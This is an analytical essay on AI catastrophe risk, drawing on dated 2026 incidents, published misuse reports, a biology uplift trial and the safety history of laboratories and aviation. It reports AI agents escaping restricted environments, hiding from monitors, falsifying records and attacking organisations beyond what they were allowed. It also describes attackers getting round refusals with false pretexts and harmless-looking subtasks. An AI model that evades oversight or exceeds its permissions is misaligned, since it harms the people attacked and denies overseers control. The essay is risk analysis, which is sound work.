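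OpenAI paused training again after the escape of 20 September, and this time it also suspended other work in which its most capable models could use tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber tests and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

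Both companies gave up weeks of work on important projects, even though they are rivals in a very fast-moving market. This suggests that competition does not always defeat caution.

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra is the decision that fits LeCun's rule most closely. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company abandoned a public release planned for October because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The tests revealed a danger, and the company acted before customers had the model. Outsiders can't tell how much the decision cost OpenAI, or whether the company would have made it in a year with less bad publicity.

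The other pauses came later than the rule implies. OpenAI paused in July after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and in September after an agent had escaped. Anthropic's suspension followed the discovery that its models had breached three organisations. In May and June, when OpenAI had only warning signs, it did not pause. These cases are much better evidence that developers stop after harm than that they stop when they see danger, and preventing a catastrophe would require stopping before the harm.

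Some people at OpenAI seem to have seen part of the danger earlier. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* relays a Reuters investigation in which five people said staff had taken security worries to executives and the board. One problem was that researchers often changed internal testing tools without checking each change rigorously for security. OpenAI replied that it regularly reviews the security of its internal tools and keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems. According to the same report, the company moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. This is a large commitment, but it came after the attack.

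The September escape tested the improvements. In its August report, OpenAI had promised round-the-clock alerts for serious misbehaviour and said it expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. California alleges that OpenAI detected the September agent within minutes but let the training run continue for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that is right, the new alert system worked on that occasion but the pause procedure failed.

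The pauses were also short. Two of them stopped training, one for two weeks and the other for 11 days. That is enough time to repair software and improve monitoring, but hardly enough to find out why models attack things they shouldn't and to show that a remedy works on the next generation of models.

Before restarting in October, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The company fixed these and announced that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that take more effort, and the July agents put in a great deal of effort. METR and Redwood hadn't verified the repairs to the weaknesses they had reported, although OpenAI told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards.

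### Changes to the companies' own rules

In February 2026, before any of these attacks, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

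The manager in Karnofsky's imagined company makes this argument, and it has some merit. But a leading company is most likely to have close competitors when the race is most intense, so the new policy drops the pledge when people would most want it.

Anthropic suspended some of its training that summer even though its old pledge no longer bound it, so a company can pause for a few weeks without having promised to. The change matters more for long pauses, because they could make a company fall behind its competitors. None of the pauses in 2026 tested whether a developer would accept falling behind.

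According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, after finding that GPT-6 Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. The new version may well be stricter, but a company that writes its own rules can also relax them when they become expensive, and the agreement that major AI companies have since signed with the White House isn't binding.

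California is asking a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its systems, and to impose civil penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. The court might count violations very differently, and the state is also seeking damages. Even so, an order to change its practices would probably restrain OpenAI more than the penalties.

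### What failures short of catastrophe can show

People can take these incidents as a warning of something much worse or as a sign that developers learn from their mistakes. The July attack had several features that people who fear a catastrophe have long described. Hundreds of agents cooperated on a project nobody had assigned, knew that it was wrong, and worked on ways to falsify the record while their developer was unaware. By 19 July, agents running on another of OpenAI's models had administrator access to some of the company's research systems, so staff could hardly rely on those systems to contain the agents.

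On this view, the damage was limited largely because the agents were only trying to pass a test. A similar group might have attacked more than one company if its task had rewarded wider destruction, or had been one that being switched off would have hindered. That is possible, but nobody has shown it, and METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done more harm in other circumstances. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, who helped reconstruct the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

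The more hopeful view is that new technologies become safe through incidents like this one. The failure did limited damage, the people involved found and published its causes, and the developer rebuilt its defences. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Companies often make such claims with hindsight, but California's complaint provides some independent support for this one. In July OpenAI took days to notice that its agents had escaped, and it needed the victim's help to understand what they had done. In September it noticed within minutes, and the only known result was a conversation with a chatbot.

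Detection has improved a great deal, and much more than prevention has. An agent escaped less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan to stop escapes, and more agents escaped in the company's own tests before it resumed training. Those later escapes came during a deliberate search for weaknesses, so they are also evidence that the company is now looking for problems before they hurt anyone.

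The record can't yet settle which view is right, because both predict roughly what has happened so far. If developers' corrections will keep working, there should be survivable failures now and fewer serious ones later. If corrections will fail against more capable systems, there should still be survivable failures now. Suppose someone thinks the two equally likely, and judges that the events of 2026 had a 60 per cent chance of happening if corrections will keep working and a 50 per cent chance if they won't. The events should then raise that person's confidence in correction only from 50 to about 55 per cent. (Both chances are invented, and a pessimist could reasonably reverse them.)

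The time between an alarm and a shutdown may be a better guide to risk than the number of incidents. The July agents took nearly 13 hours from first running code to gaining administrator access across several of Hugging Face's systems. A team that noticed within minutes and stopped them two hours later would have prevented most of the intrusion. This safety margin will shrink as agents become faster, unless developers also learn to stop them sooner.

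## Evidence on deliberate misuse

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, but people have also deliberately used AI agents to break into organisations. The companies whose models they used have published accounts of these attacks, which are the main evidence of what malevolent actors do with AI. Measuring how much AI helps them requires a comparison with similar people who don't have it, and such comparisons are much rarer.

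### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into other organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

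The human operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Developers train Claude to refuse such requests, but the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and gave it tasks that each looked innocent in isolation.

Several security experts doubted this account. According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Daniel Card called it a marketing stunt, and Dan Tentler asked why the models cooperated so readily with the attackers when other users get obstruction and invented answers. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont as complaining that Anthropic had published no technical traces that would let others check its claims. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic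 for disclosing the attack but said nobody could tell which tasks AI had accelerated.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the traces privately. He conceded that people had done the hardest part, which was building the software that directed Claude. He thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude.

The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is Claude's share of the work, not the group's gain in output. If people still do the other 10 to 20 per cent and Claude's share takes none of their time, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. Klein's estimate of ten people is at the top of that range. The real gain was probably smaller, because people also had to build the software and check Claude's results. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, or presented public information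 as an important discovery.

The critics have a good case against the word "autonomous", but a much weaker one against the claim that AI helped. A spy agency that needs fewer skilled people for each target can attack more targets, even if every technique is old.

### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable ones, so they aren't typical. The table lists six, with Anthropic's assessment of who was responsible for each.

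| Who | Aim | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Operators linked to Russian state espionage | Intelligence on Ukraine and on military drones | More than 20 organisations targeted; over 300,000 identity records taken from a North African government body |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Extortion | Over a terabyte of data taken from one company; data on about 200 client organisations taken through another |
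| Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | Espionage | About 50 organisations targeted; several previously unknown software flaws found |
| One French-speaking activist | Political | About 140,000 records taken, including people's political opinions |
| A group in northern Yemen | Guided rockets and long-range missiles | One guided rocket test-fired, apparently without success |
| Freelancers in Russia | A swarm of attack drones able to choose human targets | Software tested in simulation and on real circuit boards |

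These are serious harms, but none is close to a catastrophe. The thieves and spies wanted money or information, which fits the earlier point that most malevolent actors need the world to keep functioning. The weapons developers wanted to kill people, but with conventional weapons.

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its best example is the activist, who alone kept up a campaign against several political organisations for a month. A year earlier, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware. The other cases support the conclusion less well. One of the Chinese undergraduates had interned at a security company, and the group in Yemen already had rockets and people who understood them. The group used Claude in place of software engineers, which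 could speed up an existing weapons programme but wouldn't create one.

Anthropic also described five biological cases in which even the intent is unclear. In May 2026 its filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. The work was to take place at a military institute, but research of this kind can also lead to vaccines. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it says the cases aren't evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude is making worse.

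In another case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu. The filters on Anthropic's better models blocked the subject, so the researcher used two of its weakest models. Anthropic judged that they had helped mostly with clerical work and provided limited uplift.

All these accounts come from Anthropic and concern its own product, and outsiders can't check most of the details. The company has reasons to make its models look powerful and its investigators look effective, although disclosing that a missile programme used Claude is not good publicity. The accounts also cover only the misuse of Claude that Anthropic detected. They would not include a careful group that hid its purpose or ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

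The cases also cannot show what the same people would have achieved without AI. Russian intelligence services, for example, were stealing government e-mail long before chatbots existed. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group working without AI, and the largest experiment that had one was about biology.

### A randomised trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.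 The people who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

Hong and colleagues chose in advance to use completion of the three core tasks as their main measure. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). Two more successes with AI would have reversed the order, so the small deficit is not evidence that AI made completion less likely.

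The trial was also much less sensitive than its designers had intended. They had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without, while specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 per cent. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The AI group did better on some other measures. About 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

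Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. The model gives about an 86 per cent probability that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it is more informative than "no significant difference".

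One reason AI didn't help more may be that the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and beginners had trouble recognising the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment. The AI group thought AI was less helpful after eight weeks than after two, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

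### Newer models and more skilled users

This trial does not prove that AI is useless to people who want biological weapons. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. Most of the models they tested came out before August 2025, and developers have since released several generations of better ones. People may also have become better at using AI.

The same model may be more useful to an experienced biologist than to a beginner, because the biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. Experts also start with a much higher chance of success, so AI that multiplies that chance by a given factor adds more danger when the user is an expert. If *N* groups each succeed with probability *p*, and AI multiplies that probability by *u*, the expected number of extra successes is *N* × *p* × (*u* − 1).

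A trial that tests only novices could miss most of the danger, even if it measures perfectly how much AI helps them. Suppose a thousand novices each have a one-in-10,000 chance of making a dangerous weapon, and ten skilled groups each have a 30 per cent chance. If AI multiplies every chance by 1.4, the expected number of successes rises by 0.04 among the novices and by 1.2 among the skilled groups. The chances in this example are invented, and nobody knows whether the multiplier would be the same for both.

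The trial also made some things easier than in reality. It provided a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, and participants could attempt tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. With the filters off, the AI group faced fewer restrictions than ordinary customers do. These advantages could offset some of the ways the trial understates what a malevolent novice could do.

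For newer models, the main evidence is the developers' own assessments. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it treated the model as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model had not reached the next level, which concerns new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced malevolent groups. The trial tested weaker models on people without such resources, so its results are consistent with this assessment.

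OpenAI reached a similar point in cybersecurity. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. A model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

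Developers make these judgements about what their own models could do for an attacker. They have some incentive to exaggerate, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds impressive, but the classifications also oblige them to restrict what they sell. The UK institute's later test independently supports the cyber judgement, since Astra took control of a hardened network, though nobody was defending it. No comparable public test supports the biological judgement. A trial like Hong and colleagues' with trained biologists and 2026 models would be far more informative, but hard to run safely.

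### How malevolent actors get access

A group that wants a powerful model can train one, pay to use someone else's, steal one or download one that a developer has published. Training offers the most independence but is the least practical route, because it takes a skilled team, a supply of chips and, by the 2024 estimate, $100 million for a leading model. None of the actors in Anthropic's cases is known to have built one.

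Most of those who misused Claude did so through an account, and they often hid behind resellers or used access keys stolen from legitimate customers. The French-speaking activist ran a whole campaign on stolen keys. Banning accounts helps only temporarily. After Anthropic shut down the platform behind the chikungunya application, its operator returned within days, and the platform began using other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

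A stolen key gives an attacker much less than a stolen model does, because the company can cancel the key, and its filters check every request until then. Someone who copies the parameters can keep them indefinitely and train the model to stop refusing requests. Anthropic describes one criminal group that attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt failed, and the group never entered Anthropic's own systems. That is encouraging, but the group was after money, and a determined state could spend far more. OpenAI's agents also easily gained control of some of the company's research systems from inside, which is a reason to doubt the industry's defences.

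Developers now try to keep their models' most dangerous abilities from most users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards, with only the more restricted version, Fable, available to everyone. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI designed Astra's extra safeguards to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. These safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to loosen them.

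There is some evidence that such restrictions work. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or the Mythos models between December and August, apart from one case of copying. But Fable had been available for only a few months, and some users may have avoided detection. Attackers can also switch to models with weaker safeguards. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu did this when it gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable and turned to an older Claude model and a rival's leading model.

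### Copied and published models

Zhipu was using distillation, training one model on the answers of another. The technique is standard and often legitimate, but Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of using it secretly and on a very large scale. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. The accusations and figures come from Anthropic, which competes with these developers. If they are broadly right, a company can reproduce part of a leading model's ability without paying the full cost of developing it.

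Distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the copied answers contain little about either subject, because better general reasoning helps with both. The developers it accuses of distillation are businesses that want better products, not malevolent actors in the sense used here, so one ordinary team may be weakening another's precautions.

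The danger is much greater if the copier publishes its model's parameters, as Alibaba has done with some earlier models, because no company can monitor what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers or ban them from using it. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Chinese military researcher was already running a model on a private network alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defences.

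How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the restricted ones, and on what people do before the open models catch up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that defenders have early access to a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and they repair half of the remaining flaws every six months. A six-month lag would leave half the flaws for attackers who get an equally good open model, while an 18-month lag would leave an eighth. The same delay would probably help less in biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than repairing software.

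People take a lot of trouble to avoid the lag, which is one sign that it still matters. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for Chinese state hackers to use Claude in 2025, when they could have used a private model without an American company watching. She suspected that they wanted to be seen. The cases of 2026 make a simpler explanation more likely. Many of those users went to great lengths to hide but still chose Claude, presumably because they found it better than the models they could run in private. This is only weak evidence about malevolent actors in general, because Anthropic didn't see the ones who were satisfied with private models.

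### Dependence on ordinary teams

In every case here, the AI that helped malevolent actors came from an ordinary team, even though some of these actors have their own weapons, spies and laboratories. That supports Goertzel's guess that malevolent groups would be slower than the technology industry to build advanced systems.

The earlier invented comparison gave each of fifty malevolent actors a 1 per cent chance a year of obtaining a powerful system, but these cases show that two kinds of access need separate figures. For a good commercial model with its safeguards on, 1 per cent is far too low, since an activist with stolen keys could get one. For a leading model with its safeguards removed, there is no known case from which to estimate a rate. Only this second kind of access comes close to what OpenAI's and Anthropic's warnings describe.

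For now, the danger of deliberate misuse depends mostly on what ordinary teams build, how they guard it and whether they publish it. The main exception is a state with the money and talent to train its own leading model. It wouldn't need anyone else's product, so no company could stop it by cutting off access.

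## Accidents and deliberate attacks in other technologies

AI has caused no catastrophe that could show whether ordinary teams or malevolent actors are more dangerous, so both sides cite older technologies. LeCun points to jet engines and Pinker to falling accident rates, while Hendrycks and colleagues point to Challenger and Chernobyl. Either side can find a technology that supports its view, but biology is a fairer test than most because legitimate laboratories have had accidents with dangerous germs and other people have tried to use them to kill.

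### Accidents and attacks in biology

| Event | People responsible | Their aim | Deaths | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine, US, 1955 | A licensed drug company | Preventing polio | 10 | How to divide the blame between the company and its regulators |
| Influenza, worldwide, 1977 | Probably vaccine researchers or laboratory staff in China or the Soviet Union | Probably preventing influenza | No agreed figure | Whether the virus came from a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident |
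| Smallpox, Birmingham, 1978 | Experienced university virologists | Supporting the eradication of smallpox | 1 | How the virus reached the victim |
| Anthrax, Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Soviet military scientists | Making weapons, but not releasing them there | At least 66 | The true number of deaths |
| Aum Shinrikyo's germ attacks, Japan, 1990s | A rich cult with some trained scientists | Mass killing | None known | How close the cult came to succeeding |
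| Anthrax letters, US, 2001 | An army anthrax specialist, according to the FBI | Uncertain | 5 | Whether the FBI identified the right person |

Cutter Laboratories, the drug company in the polio case, resembles an ordinary AI team more closely than anyone else in the table. It made Jonas Salk's new vaccine, which used formaldehyde to kill the virus. The vaccine had passed the required safety tests, but some of Cutter's batches contained live virus (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*). About 120,000 contaminated doses went mostly to schoolchildren, and 164 people were severely paralyzed. The government had licensed the vaccine within a day, under political pressure, although Swedish researchers had presented evidence that the formaldehyde process didn't work.

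Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, caught smallpox ten months after the last known natural case. She worked on the floor above a university laboratory that studied the virus. *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (Shooter, 1980) examined five possible sources of her infection but reached no definite conclusion about how it happened. A court dismissed a prosecution of the university, which denied any fault. Hansard (1980) nevertheless records an MP referring to the university's "admission of liability", which was probably made in a separate claim for damages.

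The laboratory's head, Henry Bedson, was an expert, but he was hurrying to finish his research before the laboratory closed. Inspectors had told him that its facilities fell below international standards. Five years earlier, smallpox from a London laboratory had killed two people, and an inquiry had recommended changes meant to prevent another escape.

The 1977 influenza may have been the deadliest of these events. An H1N1 strain that had disappeared from humans in 1957 reappeared in China and spread around the world. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, compared one of its surface proteins with those of strains from around 1950 and found only four differences among 566 amino acids. Influenza changes constantly, and 27 years of circulation would have produced many more differences, so somebody had almost certainly stored the virus.

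Rozo and Gronvall think the most likely source is a trial of a live vaccine. Many samples of the virus grew poorly at high temperatures, which is typical of viruses weakened for vaccines. A leading Chinese virologist had also privately blamed trials involving several thousand military recruits. Rozo and Gronvall doubt that a single laboratory accident could explain why the virus appeared in three parts of China at almost the same time. But according to *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences*, genetic differences suggest that the virus was released about a year before anyone detected it, which would have given it time to spread from one place.

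This dispute matters more for deciding which virus experiments to allow than for comparing good-faith failures with attacks, because a vaccine trial and a laboratory accident would probably both count as good-faith failures. Only a deliberate release would clearly count as an attack, and Rozo and Gronvall consider a deliberate release unlikely.

Fear of an epidemic may have caused the 1977 epidemic. In 1976 a swine influenza killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and the US began a national vaccination programme, although the virus never spread beyond the recruits at the base. *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic* (Burke and Schleunes, 2024) begins its account of the 1977 virus with these events. Dhawan and colleagues find it plausible that a Chinese or Soviet vaccine facility thawed an old strain in response.

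The 1977 virus was mild. Rozo and Gronvall cite a death rate from American records of below 5 per 100,000, compared with 6 for ordinary seasonal influenza. If that rate had held worldwide, up to about 200,000 of the 4.2 billion people alive at the time would have died. This is a rough ceiling, and published estimates vary widely.

### Cases that don't fit the division

Someone at Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and nobody replaced it. The machines ran for several hours and blew anthrax over the neighbourhood. Workers had already complained about the filters and about neglected maintenance. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police destroyed most of the hospital records. Witnesses put the death toll at about 105, though Dhawan and colleagues mention one claim of a thousand. Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident 13 years later.

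Ordinary carelessness at a Soviet weapons facility killed people in Sverdlovsk. Nobody intended the deaths, but they would not have happened without the weapons programme the facility belonged to, which violated a treaty the Soviet Union had signed.

Aum Shinrikyo fits the description of a malevolent actor much better, since it wanted to bring about the end of the world. It had money, property and members with scientific training. It tried to spread botulinum toxin, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of its building in Tokyo. The anthrax was a practically harmless strain that vets use in vaccines. The cult did more damage with a chemical weapon, killing 13 people when it released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

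Aum's failure with germs supports Goertzel's view that malevolent groups are less capable than legitimate scientists. But Aum chose the wrong strain, which a good enough adviser could have corrected, so its failure is weaker evidence about a similar cult with a capable AI model.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had sent them. Ivins killed himself before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from. The sender wrote in the letters that they contained anthrax or that the reader should take penicillin, which suggests that the sender wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible.

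If the FBI was right, the attacker got his skill and material from a legitimate institution, so screening outsiders would not have stopped him. Yampolskiy pointed out that an AI company faces the same danger from an employee with access to its models.

### What the death tolls can show

Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 29 caused deaths. Besides the cases in the table, many investigators blame a laboratory for the 1995 epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease. The epidemic infected at least 100,000 people and killed about 300. In peacetime, laboratory accidents have probably killed more people than cults and lone attackers have killed with germs.

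That comparison uses totals, and there are far more legitimate laboratories than groups like Aum, so an average laboratory could still be much less dangerous than an average group of that kind. Rozo and Gronvall also think that a laboratory accident has probably never caused a global epidemic.

The result changes when the comparison includes states at war. Japan's army spread plague and other diseases in China before and during the Second World War, killing at least thousands of people. Nuclear technology is even stronger evidence for the view that deliberate harm is the greater danger, because the two atomic bombs of 1945 killed more than 100,000 people, far more than the usual estimates for Chernobyl. The closest equivalent in AI would be a state with its own leading model, rather than a terrorist who had stolen access to one.

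Good-faith work has also endangered the whole planet at least once. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons, which manufacturers introduced for refrigerators and fire extinguishers without knowing that they would damage the ozone layer. The damage built up slowly enough for scientists to discover the cause and governments to agree on a ban, but faster damage on the same scale might not have left time for either.

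### How a skilled organisation accepts a known fault

Cutter didn't know that its batches were dangerous. NASA did know about the fault that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986.

Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. After some early flights, engineers found that hot gas had reached the rings, which the design was meant to prevent. But the shuttles had returned safely, so managers began to treat some damage as normal, and each further success seemed to confirm that the safety margin was large enough. The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that built the boosters warned that cold weather would stiffen the rings and advised a delay. Managers overruled them, a seal failed, and all seven people on board died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this gradual change of standards the "normalization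 of deviance".

The managers' mistake was partly statistical. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. Even if every flight had carried a 4 per cent risk of disaster, the first 24 would have had about a 38 per cent chance of all succeeding. Some managers put the risk at one in 100,000, while some engineers put it nearer one in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

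NASA had little to fear from rivals by 1986, but it had put itself under pressure by promising a demanding launch schedule. An AI company with no competitors could do the same by announcing a release date.

### Whether accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his book *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will produce serious accidents however good their operators are. He was concerned with systems that have two properties:

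- **Complex interactions.** Parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see.
- **Tight coupling.** One failure quickly causes the next, with little slack or time to intervene.

A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but its problems spread slowly enough for people to sort them out. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators didn't notice that an important valve was closed because a maintenance tag covered an indicator light. Extra safety equipment can make matters worse because it adds parts that can interact.

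Perrow also thought that such systems need two incompatible kinds of management. Operators need freedom to investigate strange events, which favours local control. But they must also respond instantly and in a coordinated way, which favours strict central control.

Other researchers studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants that had very few serious failures, and called them high-reliability organisations. Their staff report mistakes, study near misses and constantly look for new ways things could go wrong. Some also seem to have found a way round Perrow's dilemma. An aircraft carrier has a strict hierarchy, but even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can stop a landing.

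Neither theory is easy to refute. Perrow gives no accident rate, so a long safe period doesn't prove him wrong. His opponents chose to study organisations that had already done well, and some of these may have been partly lucky. The most reasonable conclusion is that good management can make accidents much rarer without eliminating them, which is enough for a technology whose worst accident is survivable.

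AI companies would find it hard to copy these organisations. A carrier's crew practises the same operations for years with equipment that engineers understand well, while an AI company replaces its main system every few months. Networks of AI agents also seem to have both of Perrow's properties, since OpenAI's agents found an unplanned way to communicate and then spread an attack within hours.

### Why flying became safe

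Commercial aviation is the optimists' strongest example. Aircraft are complex and crews often have little time to correct a mistake, but airlines now have well under one fatal accident per million flights, a rate many times lower than in the early years of jet travel.

The makers of the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, did the kind of testing that LeCun expects of engineers. They repeatedly pressurised a section of the cabin to see when the metal would crack. But they had already exposed that section to a higher pressure, which made it more resistant to cracking than the cabins of real aircraft. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, killing 56 people. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a water tank, reproduced the failure and published their findings, so rival manufacturers could avoid the same mistake.

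Competent builders and honest tests didn't prevent the disaster, but they helped prevent many later ones. It also helped that each crash was limited in size, that there were enough crashes and near misses to reveal patterns, and that investigators independent of the manufacturer published the causes. Regulators could then force every airline to make repairs or stop flying.

The system works badly when regulators hesitate. Faulty flight-control software contributed to the crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018, but most of the fleet kept flying. A second crash less than five months later brought the death toll to 346.

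Grey and Segerie find a similar pattern in the drug industry, where companies compete fiercely but rarely try to win by cutting safety tests. Companies must prove that a drug is safe before they can sell it, and they face enormous damages claims if it turns out to be unsafe. AI developers mostly work without such rules.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The lessons about people carry over to AI fairly well, because AI companies also employ experts who work to deadlines, rely on imperfect tests and sometimes ignore warnings. The technical lessons apply less well because an AI system, unlike a germ or an aircraft, might pursue goals and could exploit gaps in its safety checks.

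This undermines a standard method of preventing accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, so that one layer catches what another misses. If three layers each miss one failure in ten, independently of each other, one failure in a thousand gets through all three. An AI agent that searches for gaps may get through much more often. A developer then has to plan for an accident as if it were an attack, even if nobody intends harm.

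AI agents also have no accident record comparable to those of laboratories and airlines. American laboratories have to report accidents with the most dangerous germs, and *The 1977 H1N1 influenza virus reemergence demonstrated gain-of-function hazards* (Furmanski, 2015) cites 96 reports of such germs escaping containment in 2010 alone. Most such breaches stay inside the building, and counting them lets researchers begin to estimate how often a small failure becomes a large one. Aviation has even better figures, because airlines count every flight.

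People can switch off an AI system but not a virus, though that helps only if they know where all the copies are. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* reports that in 2005, laboratories in 18 countries accidentally received samples of an influenza virus that hadn't circulated among people since 1968. Health authorities knew which laboratories had the samples, so they could tell them to destroy the virus. The developer of an open-weight model can't do the same because it doesn't have a list of everyone who has a copy.

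## What experts and forecasters estimate

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have to rely on people's judgement, because it can't be calculated from AI's own record or the history of other technologies. None of the surveys described here directly measures the risk from ordinary teams. To measure it, researchers would have to ask separately how likely well-meaning developers and people with harmful aims are to cause a catastrophe. Most have asked only about AI in general.

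### Kruel's interviews

Between 2011 and 2013, Alexander Kruel, who wrote for the community blog LessWrong as XiXiDu, e-mailed questions to AI researchers and other academics. At first he asked for the probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI", meaning an AGI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved to be safe. In the later wording, reprinted in Gyrodiot (2020), he asked only about extinction within 100 years. In both versions he asked people to assume that somebody had built such a system, but he didn't specify who or why, so the answers cover both a company's mistake and a terrorist's success.

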